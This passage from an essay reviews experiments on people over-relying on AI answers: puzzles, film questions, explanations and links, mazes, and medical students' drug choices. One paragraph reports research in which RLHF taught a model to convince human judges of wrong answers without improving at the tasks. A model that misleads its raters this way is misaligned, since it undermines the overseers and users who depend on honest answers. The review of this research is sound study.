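Whether access helps on average depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right on a share *p* of the puzzles, the expected score with access, in per cent, is:

71.0 × *p* + 31.5 × (1 − *p*)

Access helps when it raises the score above the 45.8% that people scored alone. The break-even value of *p* is about 36% (14.3 ÷ 39.5). This figure is rough, because moving the score without AI to either end of its 95% confidence interval, 42.5% or 49.2%, shifts the break-even to 28% or 45%.

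| Assistant's accuracy | Expected score with access | Score from copying every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 46% | 36% |
| 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 70% | 59% | 70% |
| 90% | 67% | 90% |
| 99% | 71% | 99% |

On these figures, access would help slightly even if the assistant were somewhat less accurate than its users. This is possible because people rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, and they may have asked mainly about puzzles they couldn't solve. With a very accurate assistant, using it too little would be the bigger problem. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, people who asked about only half of the puzzles would score about 67%, 23 points less than if they had copied its answer to every puzzle.

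The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way however accurate the assistant was, which is unlikely. With a 99% assistant they would probably learn to ask more often and check less, which would raise their scores when it was right and lower them when it was wrong. With a 36% assistant they might stop asking, if they could tell it made mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the assistant's errors are as tempting as those Shaw and Nave chose, but people might find odder errors easier to reject.

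### Time limits, money and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people could consult the assistant on every puzzle except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy on the puzzle without the assistant from 46.9% to 32.6%. People with the limit consulted the assistant on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for people without it, although Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to increase reliance. They also found no reliable sign that the limit changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

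Among people who used the assistant at least twice, those with a time limit solved 71.3% of the puzzles where the assistant was right and 12.1% of those where it was wrong. Those without a limit solved 80.0% and 20.4%. A correct assistant kept scores well above what people managed alone, but it did not reduce the effect of the time limit. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, the limit lowered scores by 13.5 points both when people worked alone and when the assistant was right. Shaw and Nave nonetheless conclude that a correct assistant can buffer the effects of time pressure.

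The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether money and feedback would make them more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so the treatment made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Since everyone in this group had both money and feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

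The same treatment also helped people when they worked alone, and by more.

| | Control group | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Assistant right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Assistant wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Break-even accuracy | 31% | 53% |

With a wrong assistant, the control group did 11.7 points worse than when working alone, and the motivated group did 18.7 points worse. The motivated group followed fewer wrong answers but lost more because they could solve more puzzles themselves. An assistant would have to be right on about 53% of the puzzles to help them on average. The break-even rates in this experiment are less certain than the 36% from the first, because each participant answered only one puzzle without the assistant.

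### Who surrenders, and what the word covers

Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments and looked at the occasions when someone consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer. They classify 73.2% of these as cognitive surrender, because the person followed the wrong answer, and 19.7% as cognitive offloading, because the person rejected it and got the puzzle right. In the remaining 7.1%, the person rejected the answer but was still wrong. Money and feedback reduced the share of surrender to 57.9%.

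This classification uses people's answers to infer how they thought. It counts someone as surrendering if they copied the answer without reading the rationale, if they read the rationale carefully and found it convincing, or if they had already thought of the tempting answer and took the assistant's agreement as confirmation. The experiments therefore show that people followed wrong answers, but they are weaker evidence that people had stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be the best policy when the system is statistically better than the person. They define surrender by how someone reaches an answer, so surrendering to a reliable advisor can be sensible and still leave the person unable to say when or why they deferred.

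People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow the assistant. Those who enjoy effortful thinking, or who did well on a two-minute reasoning test, were generally less affected by its errors. In the first experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5, and the same increase in the reasoning score cut those odds by about three-quarters. In the second experiment, the reasoning score did not predict whether people followed the assistant. Participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the assistant.

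### Film questions and "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave scored answers as right or wrong. Outside a test, people can also suspend judgement, declining to answer because they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in which the main outcome was whether people suspended judgement.

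Participants received six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. These details were chosen because people seldom write about them online, so a language model would be likely to invent an answer. The advice came from StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash, which got the questions wrong almost every time. Participants could always leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know.

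In the first experiment, people without AI suspended judgement on 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model did so on 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored replies. This time the rates were 44% and 3%.

Three further experiments added payments for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. The second experiment also asked people after each question how confident they were. The third dropped the confidence question and reminded people of the payments with each question. In the fourth, the advice appeared automatically beside each question.

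| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth, unrequested advice | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth, unrequested advice | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

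People in the second experiment suspended judgement less often even without AI, possibly because being asked about their confidence encouraged them to guess. The effect of AI was large in every comparison, and about as large when people had not requested the advice. This matters because search engines increasingly show AI-generated summaries by default. In the third experiment, people requested advice on more than five of the six questions when nothing was at stake, so showing it automatically changed little.

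The researchers preregistered a prediction that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. The data did not support the prediction in any of the three experiments. In the third, payment raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Proportionally, the rate rose by about a quarter without AI and more than quadrupled with it. So people with AI still responded to money, but they remained far less willing to say "I don't know" than people without it.

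Payment also made people request advice less often, on 4.93 questions instead of 5.44 in the second experiment and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the third. Among people with AI available, payment raised accuracy in all three experiments. Even so, following the advice was expensive. Under the payment rule, writing "I don't know" lost nothing, and answering was worthwhile only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. People with AI in the second experiment would have lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for people without it.

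The fall in "I don't know" answers is less surprising where no money was at stake. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so a person with no idea had no reason to prefer a blank space to the model's suggestion. The fall in accuracy is harder to explain this way. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Some of them must have accepted a wrong suggestion in place of an answer they knew or could have worked out.

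The scores of people with AI and no money at stake suggest that they copied nearly all of its replies. They scored between 7% and 11%. A person who copied every reply would score about 6%, because a few of the three stored replies for each question were not entirely wrong. One reply gave "green" for a cartoon turtle, which the answer key accepts. Another described a football uniform as white with dark blue trim, and the key accepts "white". Counting that reply as correct would raise the copier's score to 11%.

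### Confidence

Access to AI made people more confident in both sets of experiments. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the assistant rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, 11.7 points higher than people without it. People who received more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, where people rated their confidence on each puzzle separately, they were as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right.

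A person who has consulted a reliable advisor should be more confident, so a rise in confidence is a mistake only if it exceeds the rise in accuracy.

| | Average confidence (0–100) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment, without AI | 65 | 46% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment, with AI | 77 | about 51% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, second experiment, without AI or payment | 30 | 28% |
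| Marcoccia and colleagues, second experiment, with AI, no payment | 76 | 10% |

Comparing people's confidence ratings with their accuracy is informative, although a confidence rating is not exactly a probability. People solving the puzzles were overconfident without AI, and access to a half-reliable assistant widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by about 6 points. People answering film questions without AI were good at judging how little they knew. With AI, the gap grew from 2 points to 66 because confidence rose and accuracy fell. When money was at stake, people with AI were still at 73.5.

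Part of this confidence may be trust in the chatbot, since a person who copies an answer is rating the chatbot's knowledge as much as their own. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people separately about their confidence in the AI and in themselves. Participants planned events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or none, and the advice raised both kinds of confidence.

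The researchers had also removed an important step from the AI's plans to see whether people would notice. Those who chose to take or rely on the advice wrote more detailed plans, probably because the AI's text was long, but they did not check that text thoroughly and missed key information. This resembles the omission errors in Skitka's flight simulation. A person checking a plan for errors can find every sentence sensible and still miss such a gap.

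### From rigged answers to ordinary use

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool because the advice was usually wrong, but this doesn't follow. Whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe, and participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Someone whose chatbot had usually been right about films had reason to expect correct answers. The wrong answers were also specific and fluent, and nothing in the experiment revealed the errors to participants. The results show what happens when people follow their ordinary habit of relying on a chatbot and the advice is unusually bad, but they don't show that the habit is bad.

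Stronger models would have given much better advice. In July 2026 Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to three newer models. By their answer key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave acceptable answers to five, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to at least three. A person who copied GPT-5.5 would have got 83% right, about three times the score of people working alone. The large drop in "I don't know" answers would then have been an improvement, because people who didn't know an answer would have learned it. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually correct.

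Their participants earned a base payment of 30 pence, and 10 cents was at stake on each question. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat checking as a choice about effort, which implies that people should check more when a mistake could damage their health or savings. The results with payment are consistent with this, since small sums made people request and follow less advice. But most of the effect remained, and the experiments can't show how much would remain with larger sums.

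Outside the laboratory, people can also consult other sources. Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside aids, while Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether theirs looked anything up. Looking at a still from the film would have settled the colour of a uniform in a few seconds. But people might not have looked, since the high confidence ratings suggest that many would not have seen the need.

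Other features of the experiments may make people look more careful than they usually are. Participants knew they were in a study, and Shaw and Nave's puzzles were short enough to check with simple arithmetic. Both sets of experiments lasted only one session, so people had little time to get used to accepting the assistant's answers. A mostly reliable chatbot would give them more reason to form that habit. Monica drives an old blue Toyota, but all three newer models failed the question about her vehicle. GPT-5.5 described it as a scooter, and someone who had just received five good answers from it would have had little reason to doubt the sixth.

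## Experiments on answers that come with explanations

The assistant in Shaw and Nave's puzzles always gave a short rationale with its answer, so their results can't show whether the rationale made people more likely to follow a wrong answer. Other researchers have tested this by showing people the same kind of answer with and without reasons.

Researchers had reason to expect that explanations would help people judge answers. If a chatbot says only that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, a reader who doesn't know the true share has nothing to check. If it adds that Brazil has 213 million people and the continent has 430 million, the reader can work out that the share is about half. Wrong answers should come with faulty explanations more often than right answers do, so people who read the explanations should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

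### An early setback, and an objection to it

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative, or answer questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that this happened even when humans had written the explanations, and that people did worse on the questions the AI got wrong than they would have alone.

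The AI was no more accurate than its users, which matters because when an AI is much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their scores. Explanations can then appear to improve understanding when they only increase agreement.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, suggested that the results of such experiments may partly reflect their length, because people may tire and stop checking. Studies that had found over-reliance commonly used runs of 20 to 50 similar tasks. Bansal's participants, for example, judged 50 reviews or answered 20 law-school questions.

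Zhang and colleagues asked 47 people to match 50 short biographies to occupations, with help from an AI that got one biography wrong in every block of five. Over the series, people agreed with the AI more and spent less time on each biography. In most groups, the share accepting the wrong answer also rose from roughly 45% by about 1.5 percentage points per block.

If fatigue caused the rise, people who worked in short sessions should have over-relied less. Some participants took at least an hour between blocks, but they over-relied no less than people who did all 50 in one sitting. They complained about the number of sessions, so this arrangement may not have been less tiring. Another possible explanation is that people come to trust an AI more as they use it, however the tasks are spaced. Zhang and colleagues leave the question open, and their study was very unlikely to settle it with only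 47 people divided among four groups.

The objection applies less to newer experiments, several of which use only eight or twelve questions. It may also matter less than it seems, because someone who uses a chatbot every day will soon ask it more than 50 questions. If people become complacent over a long run of tasks, they could also do so in ordinary use.

### Sixteen people thinking aloud

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024. Each person tried to answer three questions, one on general knowledge, one on health or law and one in mathematics, while thinking aloud. They could send as many messages as they liked and open any links ChatGPT gave them, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

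ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and people's final answers agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and people agreed with it in 9. Their average confidence in those 9 wrong answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for the right answers they accepted.

Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. In 47 repeat attempts they changed their answer only 3 times, always from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in 8. Some became more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times. This repetition is only weak evidence that the answer is right, for the reason Goldman gave about people who copy each other's opinions.

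Links were more useful. People had checked sources on 7 of the 11 occasions when they reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. One participant first accepted ChatGPT's answer, then checked the sources and found that it had assumed the wrong board size. But ChatGPT rarely gave links unless asked, and people still accepted a wrong answer on 4 of the 30 occasions when they checked sources.

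Nine of the 16 also believed that ChatGPT's replies at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Numbered steps and citations encouraged this belief.

### Explanations and links tested separately

Sixteen people were too few to show which features of a reply changed people's answers, so Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly on their own. With each question, participants saw one reply from "Theta", an invented AI system.

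Theta's answer was either right or wrong, with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without three clickable links. Each participant saw one of each of the eight resulting kinds of reply, so Theta was right half the time. Participants weren't told this or whether their own answers were correct.

The table gives the share of people who accepted each kind of answer. The last two columns show the average score these shares imply for an advisor that is right 50% of the time, as Theta was, and for one that is right 90% of the time.

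| Theta's reply | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Score, 50% advisor | Score, 90% advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept answers in every comparison. Without links, they raised acceptance by 11 points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones. With links, they raised it by 6.5 points for right answers and 8.7 points for wrong ones. Links alone made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

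People who saw only an answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to having chosen difficult questions, on which the wrong answer tended to seem more plausible. As with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the 78.2% includes people who would have been wrong anyway.

Explanations can raise people's average score even though they increase over-reliance. An explanation does so if the advisor is right more than about 29% of the time without links (4.6 ÷ 15.6), or more than about 57% of the time with them (8.7 ÷ 15.2). If the advisor were right 90% of the time, people would score highest with both links and explanations, although they would catch fewer of its mistakes than with links alone. This assumes that people would treat such an advisor as they treated Theta.

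Explanations also satisfied people equally well whether the answer was right or wrong. On a seven-point scale of how well Theta had justified its answer, they raised the rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones. They also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones, where a follow-up might have exposed the error.

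### How often people opened the links

People opened at least one link only 26% of the time when Theta provided them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time. The rate in the think-aloud study was 64%, perhaps because a researcher was watching.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't. Those who opened a link also spent about twice as long on each question. They may have been more careful to begin with, so opening links may not explain the whole difference.

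Kim and colleagues took these links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that all of them were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is unusual. They cite other work showing that answers from AI search tools often contain claims their sources don't support, and that chatbot answers sometimes cite sources that don't exist. Since most people don't open links, bad links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone correct it.

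### Contradictions inside an explanation

The figures for Brazil at the start of this section come from one of Theta's replies, where they contradict the preceding claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Another reply included the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, followed by figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. A third described the platypus as the only mammal that does not give birth to live young, then mentioned echidnas, which don't either.

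In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. This is weak evidence that explanations help people spot errors, because it compares only three questions with nine others. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, which happened to appear in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. People might have rejected those three answers more often for other reasons, such as already knowing about a question's topic, like echidnas.

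All three explanations also supplied the facts needed to find the right answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of noticing a contradiction from the effect of learning those facts. It also can't show whether contradictions would make people reject right answers, because none of the explanations for right answers contained one. The best-supported finding is that about seven in ten people accepted an answer when the evidence against it was in the same paragraph.

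### Mazes in which explanations helped

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people to test their theory that people decide whether to check an AI's answer based on the effort involved. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some groups the AI also drew its path on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the error.

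In the first experiment, the drawn path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares), which people could easily solve alone. It reduced over-reliance in large mazes (50 by 50), where following a line is much easier than searching for a route. The researchers had also expected a benefit in medium mazes (25 by 25) but did not find one.

The second experiment replaced the drawn path with written directions, such as "left, up, right, up". These contained the same information, but people had to trace each step on the maze. They over-relied more with written directions than with a drawn path, and about as much as with no explanation.

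In the third group, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people accepted a wrong answer. The group was very small, and the colour change showed people the errors, so they did not have to check for them. A real system that could mark its own errors so reliably would not need to give wrong answers.

In the last two experiments, people over-relied less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent, with or without a drawn path. They were also willing to give up more of their pay for an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

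### Reconciling the results

These experiments suggest that the effect of an explanation depends on how much easier it makes checking the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain Bansal's results the same way. People can judge whether a review is positive about as quickly as they can read an explanation, while the explanations of law-school questions may have been too complicated to check. Kim's experiment also fits this pattern fairly well.

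| Task and explanation | What the reader must do to find an error | Over-reliance compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large maze, drawn path | Follow a line and look for a wall | Lower |
| Large maze, written directions | Trace every step on the maze | About the same |
| Small maze, drawn path | Follow a line, or solve an easy maze | About the same |
| Difficult factual question, one paragraph | Check the stated facts elsewhere | Somewhat higher |

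The explanation of Bansal's results came after the fact. The mazes were a favourable test of it because a drawn path contains everything needed to prove an exit right or wrong, whereas a reader needs another source to confirm the figures in a paragraph about population.

The effort account is also better at explaining why an explanation might fail to help than why it would lead people to accept more wrong answers. People may treat a good explanation as a sign of competence. A fluent paragraph sounds expert in a way that a list of directions through a maze doesn't, which may be why the directions left over-reliance unchanged.

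Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, found signs that explanations can both reduce and increase reliance on wrong advice. In their experiment, 200 people estimated prices with an AI's help, and some saw which features had contributed to each AI estimate. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, which was directly associated with people dropping a right answer for wrong advice less often. But greater transparency was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the decision, both of which were associated with following wrong advice more often. The researchers inferred these pathways from correlations among people's ratings and choices, which are weaker evidence than the effects of randomly assigned explanations.

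### Evidence on the same screen

If people check answers when checking is easy, putting the evidence beside the answer should make them check more often. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, people could open, on the same page, two documents that the AI had used.

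One group saw only the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. A second also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

About 64% of people opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Several things could explain the difference from Kim's experiment. The documents were easier to reach, the explanations referred to them directly, and people may have taken fact-checking more seriously than trivia.

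| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on how often people used the verdicts. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have access to evidence. That may be true, but people used wrong verdicts 4 points more often when the verdicts were explained, close to the 4.6 points that explanations added in Kim's experiment without links. An experiment of this size could easily miss such an effect.

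The low use of wrong verdicts doesn't show that evidence prevented over-reliance either, because every group had the evidence. People could also reject a verdict by choosing "do more research" without doing any, whereas in Kim's experiment they had to commit to an answer.

Participants read less of the evidence when they had an explanation. Little more than half of those with an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those without one. Reading only the explanation saves time if it summarises the documents accurately, but people who do this will miss any evidence against the verdict that it leaves out. Some participants noticed mismatches between the explanation and the evidence, and one reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations.

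### Wrong reasons for right answers

An explanation can also mislead someone when the answer is correct. If a chatbot rightly told the woman on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen and wrongly said that ibuprofen weakens warfarin, she would follow the advice but might not recognise bleeding as the danger.

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested what people learn from such explanations. They asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified 6 photographs without help, then 12 with the help given to their group, then another 6 without help. They then described each style in their own words.

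The AI's answers were always right, but in one group its explanations described features of the wrong styles. A language model scored people's descriptions of the styles, and its scores agreed well with those of two human coders.

| Help received | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, without help | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answers only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
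| Answers with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who had seen wrong explanations described the styles worst. They scored significantly lower than people who had seen only answers, but the differences from people who had received correct explanations or no help could have been due to chance. This is some evidence that giving a wrong explanation is worse than giving an answer without one, but not that it leaves people reasoning worse than if they had never used the AI.

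Spitzer and colleagues had also predicted that wrong explanations would lower people's scores when they later classified buildings alone, but the data did not support this. They still concluded that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task, partly because scores fell so far when the help ended. Scores fell by 22.7 points among people who had seen wrong explanations, but they also fell by 22.5 points among people who had seen only answers, so most of the drop probably came from losing an advisor that was always right.

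During the assisted part of the task, wrong explanations lowered accuracy to 86.0%, from 92.5% with correct ones. Some people must have rejected a right answer because the explanation didn't fit the building. Checking the explanation was sensible, but it led to under-reliance here because a wrong explanation didn't indicate a wrong answer.

### Why fluent reasons persuade

Kim and colleagues made Theta's explanations by asking the language model GPT-4o why the right answer to each question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a plausible paragraph in both cases, and participants rated the two kinds of explanation almost equally.

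People who lack the time or knowledge to check a reason tend to judge it by features they can see. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people preferred longer and more detailed explanations, and found explanations convincing even when they had little content or included details experts considered irrelevant. One participant in the think-aloud study said the more ChatGPT explained, the more they could rely on it. Warren's participants, who didn't know where the evidence came from, sometimes took statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

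Length and detail, like the quick, smooth replies that Goldman discusses, are a much weaker sign of knowledge in a chatbot than in a person.

Training may also make models more persuasive than their accuracy warrants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback tunes a model on human ratings, which reward accuracy when the raters can tell which reply is right and persuasiveness when they can't.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After training on human approval, the model was better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The judges accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. The experiment used older models and one training setup, so it can't show how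 large the effect is in current chatbots. Developers have since made more use of training in which a program checks the answer, especially in mathematics and coding. That reduces the reward for merely convincing a rater, but few questions about health or careers have answers that a program can check.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that recent AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Persuading someone to donate is different from persuading them to accept a factual answer, and being persuaded by good advice does no harm. But if people judge a chatbot's answer by how convincing its reasons sound, AI can now pass that test more easily than trained human persuaders can.

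## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Most people in the experiments described so far were answering questions on subjects they didn't know well, so they had little basis for rejecting a plausible wrong answer. A doctor who consults a machine about a case may already know the answer, or may notice that the machine's reasons don't fit the patient. That knowledge protects against over-reliance only if the doctor keeps a right answer when the machine's confidently worded answer contradicts it. Several recent experiments in medicine have measured how often doctors do this.

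### Medical students choosing a drug

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a large Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 short cases, such as a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack who needs a drug to lower his blood fats. For each case, the students divided 100 points among five possible drugs by how likely each was to be right. They then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o and divided the points again. About half the students also saw a paragraph explaining the recommendation.

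GPT-4o chose the right drug in 73.4% of the cases in the question bank, while the students had averaged 61.7% on similar questions without help. Better estimates earned the students more money and increased a donation to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

The table shows the average number of points on the right drug after the students had seen the advice.

| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation | Effect of the explanation |
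|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4 | 93.7 | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | 14.3 | 9.4 | −4.9 |

The abstract of *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives effects of 4.3 and 4.6 points, but the results table has the same 6.3 and 4.9.

With an AI that is right 73% of the time, explanations add about 3.3 points on average (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If students responded to other AIs the same way, explanations would help on average whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time (4.9 ÷ 11.2). This break-even rate is between the two from Kim's experiment, one for answers without links and one for answers with links.

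However, students could average more points on the right drug by being more certain, even if their judgement was no better. Suppose a student knows only that the AI is right 73% of the time. A student who reported that belief honestly would put 73 points on the AI's choice, split the other 27 among the remaining drugs, and average about 55 points on the right one. A student who put all 100 points on the AI's choice would average 73, but would be paid less because the payment rule punished confident mistakes. Explanations made students more certain whether the AI was right or wrong, so part of the 3.3-point gain may not reflect better judgement.

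### How a persuasive explanation can inflate trust

Khanna and colleagues explain their results with Bayes' rule, which Goldman also used for experts who agree. Let p be the chance a student gives to a drug before the AI recommends it, and μ the AI's accuracy. If the AI's mistakes fall evenly on the other four drugs, the student's new estimate should be:

p × μ ÷ [p × μ + (1 − p) × (1 − μ) ÷ 4]

A student who began at 30% should move to about 82% when an AI with 73% accuracy recommends the drug. In the model, an explanation multiplies both appearances of p × μ by exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily explanations sway the student. If exp(λq) is 2, the student moves to about 90%. Without an explanation, a move to 90% would be justified only if the AI were about 84% accurate.

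The model treats this extra movement as a mistake because it assumes that a language model's explanations are equally good, on average, for right and wrong answers. If so, a persuasive explanation is no evidence that the answer is right. Kim's participants rated the two kinds of explanation almost equally, which gives this assumption some support. But an explanation can contain medical facts that a student can use. One of GPT-4o's explanations included the fact that fenofibrate lowers LDL cholesterol less than other drugs do. A student who remembered learning this would have a good reason to become more certain.

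Khanna and colleagues also used the formula in reverse to calculate how accurate the AI would have had to be to justify each student's change of mind.

| | Implied accuracy, recommendation only | Implied accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Students who saw explanations treated the AI as more accurate than its true 73%, by about 15 points when it was right and 6 when it was wrong. But students who saw only the recommendation also overestimated it, by about 11 and 3 points, so explanations added only 3 or 4 points in each case.

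Half of the students saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single firm recommendation. Khanna and colleagues had expected the probabilities to limit the harm from explanations of wrong answers, but they concluded that showing uncertainty increased it. Students lost 6.6 points from these explanations when the AI gave probabilities and 3.1 when it did not. Each figure has a standard error of more than 2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Students who saw an explained wrong answer also kept more points on the right drug when the AI gave probabilities (11.6) than when it did not (7.3).

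### Students who began with the right answer

Wrong advice did the most harm to students who had first chosen the right drug. According to the draft by Khanna and colleagues, these students had put an average of 79.9 points on that drug before they received the advice. They left 35.7 points on it after a wrong recommendation without an explanation, and 21.3 after one with an explanation.

The same willingness to change their answers helped students who had started with the wrong drug. When the AI recommended the right drug, the points these students gave it rose from 8.4 to 74.6 if the recommendation came without an explanation, and to 88.4 if it came with one.

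Moving towards the AI's answer was often sensible, even for students whose own answer turned out to be right. If students are right 62% of the time and the AI 73%, and their mistakes are independent, the AI is right in about 63% of the cases where only one of them is. Students had no sure way to recognise the other 37%, where they were right and the AI was wrong.

In an exploratory analysis, Khanna and colleagues divided the students by how accurate and how confident their first estimates were. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the scores of accurate but unsure students by 12.4 points and those of inaccurate but confident students by 3.7. When the AI was right, explanations raised scores by 3.6 points in the first group and 14.9 in the second. Overall, explanations lowered the average score of the accurate but unsure students by 0.7 points and raised that of the inaccurate but confident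 students by 9.9.

Accurate students could lose more points on the right drug because they had put more there to begin with. After the AI gave a wrong answer with an explanation, the accurate but unsure students still had 10.0 points on the right drug, about twice as many as the inaccurate but confident ones. The harm from explanations also varied considerably within each group, and a regression showed no statistically clear difference between accurate and less accurate students when the AI was wrong.

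### Dermatologists and an assistant that cites its sources

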